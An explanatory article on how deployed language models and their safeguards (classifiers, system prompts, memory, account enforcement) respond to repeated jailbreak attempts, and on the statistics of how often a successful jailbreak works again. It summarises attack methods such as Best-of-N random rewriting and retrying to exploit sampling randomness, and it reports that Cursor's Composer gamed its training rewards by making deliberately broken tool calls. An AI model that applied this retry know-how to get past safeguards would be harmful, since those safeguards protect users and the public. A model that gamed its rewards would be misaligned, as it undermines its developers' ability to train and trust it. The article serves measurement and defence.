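# Do AI models adapt after a jailbreak, and how often does the same jailbreak work again?

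## What a jailbreak is and what it means for one to survive

Companies that sell access to language models train and configure them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into other people's computers. A jailbreak (or bypass) is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that its testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concedes that full robustness is probably impossible for any model.

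A model does not adapt after a jailbreak, because its weights stay the same until the developer installs a new version, but the developer can change the safeguards around it at any time. Until some change to the system stops it, a jailbreak that worked once may work again on a few new attempts or on nearly all of them, depending on the prompt and the model.

### The parts of a deployed chat system

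A chat service includes a model, one or more smaller models that monitor it, and a set of standing instructions, all of which look like a single program to the user. The company that runs the service can also restrict or close accounts.

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse, so these refusals come from the same weights as its other answers. How well this training resists jailbreaks varies considerably between models. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%.

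Developers guard a model with classifiers, which are separate models that read what goes in or comes out and block what they judge harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system, in which one classifier reads the user's input and another reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and it refused 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later design in which the classifier reads each output together with the conversation, because an attacker can ask the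 model to disguise a harmful answer so that it looks harmless on its own.

A block does not always look like a refusal. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifier's boundary wide enough to catch many requests that are probably harmless. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive, and false positives are the main drawback of setting the boundary this wide.

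The standing instructions, or system prompt, come before the user's message in the model's input. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts the system prompt among the settings that define the system under test, along with the temperature (explained below). The same weights can respond differently to the same jailbreak if the system prompt changes.

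Account enforcement is slower. OpenAI describes offline detection of misuse, and it has also trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt at the same time and face different safeguards. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to study and mitigate jailbreaks.

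Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. UK AISI notes that the person running such an open-weight model can switch off the classifiers around it and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer does not host the downloaded copies, so it cannot patch a jailbreak in them.

When a system has several layers of safeguards, people can disagree about whether it has been jailbroken. After a researcher claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the demonstration had only gotten past the model's conversational refusals. According to the company, a true jailbreak would also have to get past the separate classifiers and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition is defensible, but it is also convenient for the company. Anyone who claims that a jailbreak "still works"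 therefore needs to specify which layer it gets past.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Anyone who puts one question to a chat model in two new conversations will usually get two different wordings. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could write next, and the software turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the draw. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

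$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model could begin its response in only two ways, with a refusal or with a helpful answer, and the refusal scored higher by 2. At temperature 1, the model would begin with the helpful answer about 12% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it would do so about 2% of the time. At temperature 0, the software picks the higher-scoring opening, so the model would always refuse. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn. A small early difference can therefore lead to a refusal in one response and help in another.

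*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to four fairly small open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. A request counted as a flip if the five answers did not all get the same label (refusal, partial help or full help). Depending on the model, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests flipped at temperature 1, and between 4.9% and 12.0% flipped at temperature 0, where one would expect no flips. Larsen attributes the flips at temperature 0 to tiny arithmetic differences in the graphics processors and to inconsistency in the model that labelled the answers. Instability also varied widely by topic. By Larsen's measure, 89.3% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the requests about self-harm were.

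Randomness also affects output classifiers, because the text they check varies from run to run. An outside user therefore cannot easily tell why a single outcome changed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch and being switched to a weaker model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic was working to reduce such false positives at the time, so an update probably explains the change, but one try before and one after cannot rule out chance.

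### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of help and little else. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Studies differ on exactly what counts as universal, and their findings vary with the definition.

Sharma and colleagues require a jailbreak to reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out highly detailed, specific information. They reason that a non-expert attacker has many steps to complete and cannot check the answers, so an occasional or vague success is of little use. To test their classifiers, they invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with prizes of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six answered with the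 full detail.

UK AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests for a given model, and its testers found one in every system the trends report covers. Newer systems may be harder to jailbreak this way. Anthropic said in its June 2026 statement on Fable 5 that thousands of hours of attempts by UK AISI, the US government and others had not yet produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets the model to answer requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks as a precaution.

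How many tasks a jailbreak works on is separate from how reliably it works. A jailbreak can work across a whole domain but succeed only one time in fifty, and one that works on a single request can succeed every time. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores the number of distinct tasks a technique works on separately from the effort needed to turn it into an attack. A technique that needs many retries gets a low score for effort even if it is broad.

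### Attack success rate and the judge

Someone or something has to decide whether a response counts as harmful. Researchers call this the judge, and it may be a person, a list of forbidden phrases or another language model. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, built the judge into the definition. Given a harmful goal $G$, a jailbreak is a prompt $P$ for which

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

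One study compared six automated judges of whether a response is harmful with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 examples. The best judge, a Llama 3 model with a tailored prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. A simple rule that looks for refusal phrases agreed 56.0% of the time and labeled 64.2% of the harmless examples harmful.

Errors that large can reverse a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases scored the attacks at 96.0%, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were scored them at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English, which neither refused the request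 nor helped with it.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack is judged to have succeeded, under a stated number of tries. Despite the name, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it counts requests and not attempts: a request that fails 49 times and succeeds once can go down as a success. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

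$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a jailbreak has a 1% chance ($p$) of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in 90 tries is about 60%, even though the attack has not improved.

Published comparisons have mixed success rates based on one response with rates based on the best of many. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper scored its own method on the best of 392 responses to each request, but scored the rival on only one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

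### Three meanings of "survive"

The medical comparison fits the title question well, because people who ask whether a jailbreak survives may mean any of three things. They may want to know how many times a working jailbreak can be repeated before it fails, how many attempts a model withstands before one first succeeds, or how many days or model versions pass before a fix.

How often the same jailbreak works again can vary widely, as this invented example shows. Someone sends the same prompt in ten new conversations, and it works on the third, fifth and eighth tries. Twenty days later, the developer updates a classifier. The same person then makes ten more tries, and all of them fail.

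| Question | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| How many further repeats did the jailbreak get through after it first worked? | None: the fourth try failed |
| How many tries did the model withstand before it first gave way? | Two |
| How long did the jailbreak last before a fix? | Twenty days |

Nobody had patched the jailbreak by the Monday, but a user who repeated the prompt once after its first success would have concluded that day that somebody had. If the true success rate was 30%, then throughout the twenty days the next try had a 30% chance of working, the next two had a 9% chance of both working, and a person willing to try ten times had a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

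If a single prompt has a constant success rate, that rate determines both how often a successful jailbreak will work again and how many tries the model can be expected to withstand. Across many requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) doesn't determine either. Suppose two attacks are tried on the same ten requests. The first works on each request 20% of the time, while the second always works on two requests and never on the other eight. With one try per request, both have an expected ASR of 20%. With ten tries per request, the expected share of requests on which the attack works at least once rises to about 89% for the first attack and stays at 20% for the second. After a success, though, the first attack works again on the same request only 20% of the time, while the second works every time.

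Something like this happens in real models. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature on two Llama 2 models, the single-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. The ASR over 49 tries rose because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Ten tries is also a small sample. If a jailbreak succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Ten failures in a row do not prove a fix, since a prompt that still worked a quarter of the time would fail all ten tries in roughly one test out of eighteen. Conversely, if the judge wrongly flags a tenth of harmless answers, a jailbreak that no longer works will still appear to succeed about once in ten tries.

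## What can change between one attempt and the next

An ordinary deployed model does not learn from a successful jailbreak. The provider's computers read the model's weights to produce each response but do not change them, so the next person to try the prompt gets the same model. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* states that "inference is not learning", where inference means running a finished model.

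Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, recommends thinking of a model as a stateless function, which turns an input into an output and keeps nothing between calls. In symbols, the response $y$ is a random draw

$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, m, c, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $m$ for any text that a memory feature adds, $c$ for the conversation so far and $x$ for the new message. A user who finds a jailbreak changes $c$, and perhaps $m$, in their own chats. Changing $\theta$ takes a decision by the company that runs the model, which also controls the classifiers and the routing around the whole calculation.

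Companies have reasons to leave the weights $\theta$ unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that updating them needs training infrastructure, can damage the model's existing skills, and requires new evaluations and safety tests each time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats this retesting as the main obstacle. A released model's benchmark report, red-team review and external sign-off all refer to one specific set of weights, and they no longer apply once those weights change.

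The attacker can learn from every refusal. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. Adding the classifier Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts prepared in advance from 25.6% to 8.2%. The same classifier cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that rewrites its prompts based on the responses, only from 98% to 97.9%. A jailbreak that seems to work again after a few failures may therefore be a new prompt sent to an unchanged system.

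### Changes within one user's chats

Even if the prompt, the weights and the rest of the setup stay the same, the random sampling of tokens differs on every attempt. It affects only that response, unless the user continues the same chat.

If the user continues in the same chat, the software sends the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers, back through the model with each new message. Models tend to continue in the same way as the preceding text, so an earlier refusal usually makes another refusal more likely, while earlier help on a related request makes further help more likely. When someone gets one harmful answer and then several refusals in the same chat, only the text given to the model has changed, though they could easily conclude that the model itself has adapted. Because each answer depends on the earlier ones, the formula for the chance of at least one success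 in $K$ independent tries does not apply to repeated tries in one chat.

Starting a new chat clears the conversation, and sometimes waiting does too. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a temporary Gemini chat uses only its last 24 hours as context, so a refusal older than that is no longer in the input.

However, memory features can carry information into a new chat by storing facts about a user and adding them as text to later conversations. This happens in the application around the model, which stays unchanged until someone retrains it (University of Sydney explainer, 2025). Such features are now common. Meta's Muse Wonder models, for example, retain important information about a user across conversations, according to Anews' *Meta launches new AI models to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Even ChatGPT's temporary chats can draw on existing memories and custom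 instructions unless the user switches personalization off before the first message (OpenAI, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*). A person who wants to repeat a test under the same conditions needs to switch it off every time.

Consumer memory normally affects one user, but some business systems share it more widely. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company behind Spark, a memory service that shares what one agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) writes with every other agent connected to it. They tested it on customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with the model's weights fixed. When the agent was told only whether it had got each task right or wrong, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. Once it had solved a task, it solved it again on the next trial 88% of the time. Tablan and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, but the result shows that stored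 text alone can change how often a success repeats. Such memory can harm safety as well as help it, since an attacker who gets false lessons into an agent's memory can affect its later sessions, a risk that Le and colleagues also raise.

### Changes the provider makes

A provider can retune a classifier on its own servers at any time without changing the model's name. The new version then applies to every user whose messages pass through that classifier. If a prompt stopped working overnight, a stricter classifier threshold may be the reason.

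The system prompt is as easy to change, but the change affects fewer people. When a company rewrites the instructions in its own chat app, the change affects that app's users immediately. Outside developers who connect to the model directly generally write their own instructions, so a jailbreak that no longer works in the app may still work in one of their products.

Weights change less often. A provider can put a new snapshot (a saved version of a model's weights) behind an existing model name. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the usual update cycle for deployed models at weeks to months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, writes that most other providers bring out new models as named releases every few months.

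*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor ships new weights for its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, behind a setting called Auto. The company also compares versions by serving them to different users at the same time. Two people who choose Auto within the same hour can therefore get different weights, so if a jailbreak works for only one of them, the reason may be the weights rather than chance.

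A safeguard can reroute a single flagged request to a weaker model, as with Fable 5. That model's answer reveals little about whether the jailbreak would have worked on the stronger one. Users can account for this only if they know it happened. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic at first planned to degrade Fable 5's answers without notice when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Users would have had no reliable way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best effort. The plan drew heavy criticism when the model launched on a Tuesday, and by late Wednesday Anthropic had replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

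Account enforcement depends on what the user has done before. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy for its Fable and Mythos models, explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. This is another reason Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for 30 days, while automated systems check them for harmful content. The company then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. A long series of attempts can therefore lead to a restriction that no single attempt would have triggered.

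Businesses that cannot let a supplier store their data have resisted this kind of monitoring. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic had found cases of misuse through stolen customer credentials and argued that it needed to compare activity across sessions and accounts. After talks with more than 100 enterprise customers, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic adds that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to these customers' traffic, but without stored data, it has less history in which to spot a slow series of attempts.

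### How a jailbreak can reach a later model

Conversations can also change a model through training, months after they took place. Providers' terms differ on which conversations they may use.

OpenAI trains on chats from individual users unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, although it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Even if a user has opted out, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a response may add the whole conversation to the training data, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*. OpenAI does not train on data from business products or the API (the interface through which developers connect to the model) unless the customer opts in.

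Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only with the user's explicit permission. Wheeler (2025) records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company moved to an opt-out system in September 2025. The opt-out does not cover conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic says it may use these to improve its detection of violations, including by training models for its Safeguards team (*Is my data used for model training?*). Jailbreak attempts are among the chats most likely to be flagged, so this exception matters more here than the general setting.

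According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that users allow it to train on for up to five years in de-identified form. When an automated system flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If a user withdraws permission, Anthropic excludes their old and new chats from future training, but not from models it has already trained or is training at the time.

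Google trains on saved Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on, and by default deletes them after 18 months. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. When the setting is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. Google's notice lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among its reasons for processing chat data, so what users type can help change the filters as well as the model.

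None of these changes means that the model learned from the jailbreak on its own. A person or an automated system first has to notice that the answer was harmful, and a jailbreak that gets past every classifier is the least likely to be flagged. Training the model to imitate the harmful answer would reinforce it, so the example needs a label marking it as a failure, or a better answer in its place, before a developer can use it to teach refusal or retrain a classifier. Google, for example, asks its reviewers to suggest better answers. Users see no difference until the company has tested and released the result.

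### Systems that learn while in use

Researchers have built defences that skip most of these steps. In the design by Le and colleagues, a judge reads the full record of each task after the model finishes it. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a short rule on what to check for and how to respond. It adds the most relevant rules to the system prompt when later requests come in, so $s$ changes while $\theta$ stays fixed. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, this cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 17.8%. On Kimi K3, which was harder to break to begin with, the rate fell less, from 19.4% to 10.4%.

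These results are strong, but the defence learns only from attacks that have succeeded and that the judge has recognised. The judge in these experiments was the same model as the one under attack, so both may well miss the same attacks. The researchers also started each benchmark with an empty memory, so the experiments don't show how well the rules would work after months of mostly harmless traffic. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a similar defence, with fixed weights and a growing store of safety rules.

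Other designs do change weights. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that measures how far each prompt lies from its training examples. A prompt beyond a set distance triggers an update to part of the classifier's weights. Across the attacks tested, the classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, though the slowest case took 38. A jailbreak written in ordinary prose might never trigger an update, because it would fall within the set distance. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) uses detected jailbreaks, each paired with a refusal, to strengthen the defended model itself during use.

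If a public service ran such a system, one person's successful jailbreak could make the next person's identical attempt fail, possibly within minutes. Repeated tries would then be a less reliable measure of the prompt's original success rate, since each could change the odds of the next. Attackers could also try to corrupt what the system learns, for instance by getting it to block harmless requests.

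The closest commercial example is probably Cursor's Composer, which is a coding model, not a safeguard. Jackson and colleagues describe rewarding it based on how users respond to its work on their code, and testing each new version before release. The model learned to game these rewards. At one point it deliberately made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded those examples instead of penalising them. A model trained only to reduce dissatisfied follow-up messages, one of Cursor's measures of success, could similarly learn to refuse less, because a person whose jailbreak has just failed is likely to send such a message.

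Self-editing models are at an even earlier stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that altered some of its own weights to do better at maths problems. Each session started again from the original weights, and the researchers want a person to approve every version the model makes.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not describe live learning in the safeguards of their chat services. Le and colleagues write that deployed defences typically stay unchanged and retain nothing from the attacks they meet. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after working with nine engineers on a toll-road company's assistant. Companies do not publish everything about their defences, so one that learns from attacks could exist. On the public evidence, when a jailbreak stops working, the cause is probably one of the ordinary changes in this table. Only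 the change in the last row is confined to research.

| What changes | How quickly | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | With every response | That response |
| Earlier turns | With every message, until the user starts a new chat | One conversation |
| Memory and custom instructions | Between chats, until the user edits or disables them | One user, or every agent that shares the memory |
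| Rerouting to another model | With each request | The user who sent the request |
| Classifier or its threshold | Whenever the provider updates it | Everyone whose messages pass through it |
| System prompt | Whenever the app's operator edits it | Users of that app |
| Account flag or ban | After one violation or a pattern over days or weeks | One account, possibly linked accounts |
| New snapshot behind the same name | Usually weeks to months; as little as five hours for Composer | Everyone who gets that version |
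| Training on past conversations | At a later training run and release | Everyone who uses the resulting model or classifier |
| Safeguards that learn live | After each attack the system detects | Everyone behind the same safeguard |

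## Whether a prompt that worked once works again

If the provider changes nothing and the user starts a new chat each time, attempts with the same prompt differ only because of random sampling. Repeat reliability is the share of these new attempts that succeed, given that the prompt has worked once before. The most detailed measurement on commercial models is from December 2024 and covers six models. At temperature 1, jailbreaks that had worked once failed more often than they worked when researchers sent them again, on all six models.

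### One hundred reruns of each prompt

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that makes small random changes to the way a request is written, sends each version once and stops at the first harmful answer. They tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers used extra rules to exclude answers that were very short or merely restated the request. They then resent the prompts that had worked, unchanged, 100 times at temperature 1 and at temperature 0.

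The table shows the average share of reruns that produced a harmful answer. In the image column, the request appears as text inside a picture.

| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
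| Gemini Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

Hughes and colleagues report averages at temperature 1 of 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The caption of their text table instead gives 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, but the table's rows average 28.6% and 32.8%. The revision of 19 December 2024 still contains this mismatch. Weighting each model by the share of requests the attack broke on it gives 30.2% at temperature 1, which explains the 30%, but 34.4% at temperature 0, which is far from 47%. The calculations below therefore use the rows, which are the safer figures.

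Jailbreak prompts do not necessarily work again more often on models that are easier to jailbreak. The attack eventually succeeded on 95% of the requests to GPT-4o mini and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the prompts it found for Claude were much more likely to work a second time. How often a prompt works again can also depend on the type of input. Gemini Pro ranked last on this measure for text prompts but second for image prompts.

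Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds by exploiting randomness and not by finding dependable prompts. That seems only half right. A search that stops at the first success will often stop on a lucky draw, and if every version of a request had the same 1% chance of working, the winning version would go on to work in 1% of reruns. In general, if the versions have different chances $p$ of success, the expected reliability of the first one to succeed is

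$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all versions. Suppose one version in a hundred works half the time and the rest never work. A version picked at random then succeeds 0.5% of the time, but the one that the search finds has a reliability of 50%.

The real results look more like this second case. For more than half of the requests that the attack eventually broke on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 50 versions all failed, so a typical version of those requests probably worked less than one time in fifty. When the successful prompts were rerun, they worked 46% of the time on average. Their first success was partly luck, but most of them must also have been much better than the versions that failed.

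At temperature 0 the averages rise only a little, but the results for individual prompts change a lot. Most prompts either work on nearly every rerun or fail on nearly every rerun. If a prompt first succeeded at temperature 1 because the model happened to begin its answer with an unlikely word, it fails every time at temperature 0, because the model gives its most likely answer, a refusal. Gemini Pro's average is almost the same at both settings (14.9% at temperature 1 and 15.0% at temperature 0). If the split at temperature 0 were complete, about one prompt in seven would always work and the rest never would.

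The split was incomplete, because the companies' services still gave varying answers at temperature 0. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to rounding differences and to calculations being spread over many machines. Larsen gives a similar explanation for flips on open-weight models.

### A consistency score that measures the judge

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, start from a complaint familiar to anyone who has tried to reproduce a jailbreak. A published attack produces a prompt that is supposed to work, and on ten attempts it works five times. They propose a stricter score called Consistency for Attack Success. If $r_j$ is 1 when the judge's $j$-th verdict is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the score for a prompt over $k$ evaluations is

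$$\text{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

A single "safe" verdict among the $k$ makes the product zero. With $k=1$, the score reduces to the ordinary one, which requires only one harmful verdict.

They applied it to four published attacks and five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, using two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. In all 11 combinations they report, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points as $k$ went from 1 to 10. For an attack called PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. These results most naturally suggest that many jailbreaks fail when someone repeats them, especially since the abstract describes a drop that appears when a prompt "needs to succeed on more than one attempt".

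One of the paper's experiments rules out this reading. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, every curve went flat, with exactly the same success rate at $k=10$ as at $k=1$. If the attacked model had written a new answer for each of the ten evaluations, some of those answers would presumably have been refusals, and the curve would have fallen even with a consistent judge. The ten verdicts must therefore apply to the same answer, or to answers that hardly varied. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the decline entirely to the judge's randomness. The drop of 12 to 24 points therefore measures inconsistency in Llama Guard's verdicts and can't be used to estimate how often the same jailbreak would work again on the attacked models.

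The effect is even larger with a noisier judge. For a multi-turn attack, the success rate at $k=10$ was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a small rate of judging errors can greatly lower the measured success rate. If the judge recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time, ten verdicts in a row will all be "harmful" only 60% of the time, so the rule rejects a working jailbreak in two cases out of five. A majority vote over the same ten verdicts would almost never reject it. Taking only the best of many answers can overstate success, because a single mistaken "harmful" verdict is enough to count the jailbreak as working. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that sampled 100 answers to each plain request, the success rate was 100% or 50% depending on the judge.

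*Great Pretender* is also unclear about how many prompts its results are based on. The discussion of the results refers to a set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves a success rate by ten points, but an appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. Both sections report five random seeds. The four success rates quoted above are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 runs (ten prompts with five seeds each). For 50 runs, the 95% interval around PAIR's 80% is about 67% to 89%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs share the same ten prompts.

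In another part of the study, the researchers resend the prompt itself. They submit each candidate up to ten times with different seeds and keep it only if the judge finds every answer harmful. Prompts that passed ten tests scored 12 to 30 points higher in later evaluation than prompts that had passed one. This is good evidence that some jailbreaks are much more dependable than others, but even a prompt that passes all ten tests isn't certain to work again. A prompt that works 74% of the time still passes ten tests in a row about 5% of the time, so the prompts kept from a search through thousands of candidates can include some that passed by luck.

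### Other results from 2026

The closest recent evidence on the attacked model's randomness comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They put each of 100 harmful requests into the same fixed disguise and sent each resulting prompt, unchanged, 100 times to three small open-weight models from 2024. Without any defence, about half of all attempts succeeded on each model (49.7% to 51.7%).

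This is a success rate over all the prompts, including those that never worked. Repeat reliability leaves out the prompts that never work and gives more weight to those that work often, so it is at least as high. The waiting times in the paper imply that, among requests that worked at least once, the median request worked on roughly 55 to 66 of the 100 attempts, depending on the model. These prompts were more reliable than the ones Hughes and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different models and judges.

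The same prompt succeeded far less often when the model had a defence. With SAGE, which instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, the success rate dropped to 4.7% on Llama, 1.8% on Qwen and 0.2% on Gemma. A repeat success rate therefore applies only to the prompt and complete system tested, and a rate measured on an undefended model does not apply to a defended one.

Zhang and colleagues point out a weakness in defences of this kind. The model being defended also makes the safety decision, so that decision is random and can change with each retry. A separate classifier that reads the input and runs without randomness gives the same prompt the same verdict every time until somebody updates it, so a prompt that gets through once will keep getting through, and resending a blocked one is useless. For a prompt that gets through, only the model's answer and the verdict of any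 classifier that reads that answer can still vary between attempts.

In an early version of the study's experiment, the researchers ran the models at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so their hundred attempts were "one attempt replicated". A hundred identical answers would have made a jailbreak look as if it always worked, or never did, when it had effectively been tested only once. The researchers reran everything at temperature 1, and 97% to 100% of the responses were then distinct. They now recommend counting distinct responses. Some identical answers are still legitimate, because a classifier that blocks a prompt usually returns the same stock refusal.

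None of this covers the leading commercial models of 2026. One reason, according to Monteuuis and colleagues, is that systematic jailbreak testing through a company's API would probably break its terms of service, so they ran those tests only on models they could download. They did test two Claude models with 20 harmless prompts, sending each prompt ten times at temperature 0. They compared the answers to each prompt in pairs, and 98.5% of pairs matched exactly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Commercial models evidently still vary at temperature 0, some much more than others. These figures don't measure how often a refusal would turn into help, because two answers can differ by a few words and mean the same thing.

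### Why an average does not give the length of a run

An average reliability of 30% sounds as though it should predict how many times a jailbreak will work before it fails. It does so only if every prompt has the same reliability. With a constant reliability $r$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $r^n$, and the expected number of successes before the first failure is

$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

If a prompt works on 30% of attempts, the probability of five successes in a row is 0.24%, and the expected number of successes before the first failure is 0.43. At 90%, the probability of five in a row is 59%, and the expected number is 9. One run in ten still fails on the first attempt, and about half end after six successes or fewer. The average is higher than that because a few runs are very long.

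Now suppose that 30% of prompts always work and the rest never do. The average is still 30%, but the probability of five successes in a row is also 30%, more than a hundred times higher than before. A prompt that works once will keep working until somebody changes the system.

An appendix to *The Great Pretender* gives the general rule. If prompts differ in their reliability $p$, the probability that one picked at random succeeds $k$ times in a row is

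$$E[p^k]$$

and not the average reliability raised to the power $k$. As $k$ grows, this probability approaches the share of prompts that always work. The unreliable prompts drop out early, and the long runs come almost entirely from the reliable ones.

Real prompts presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Microsoft's *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* represents the differences between harmful requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how probabilities are spread between 0 and 1. The middle row of the next table uses a Beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7, chosen for illustration, in which most prompts lie near 0% or 100% and some lie in between.

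| Prompts with an average reliability of 30% | Next repeat works | Five repeats in a row work | A sixth works after five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 30% of the time | 30% | 0.24% | 30% |
| Mostly very reliable or very unreliable | 30% | 10.6% | 88% |
| 30% always work, the rest never do | 30% | 30% | 100% |

The last column matters most to someone who already has a particular jailbreak. If some prompts work more often than others, each success is evidence that this prompt is one of the more reliable ones, and after five successes the average for all prompts is a poor guide to the sixth try. If all prompts work equally often, the five successes were unusual luck and the sixth try is no more likely to succeed than the first. The average alone cannot show which case applies.

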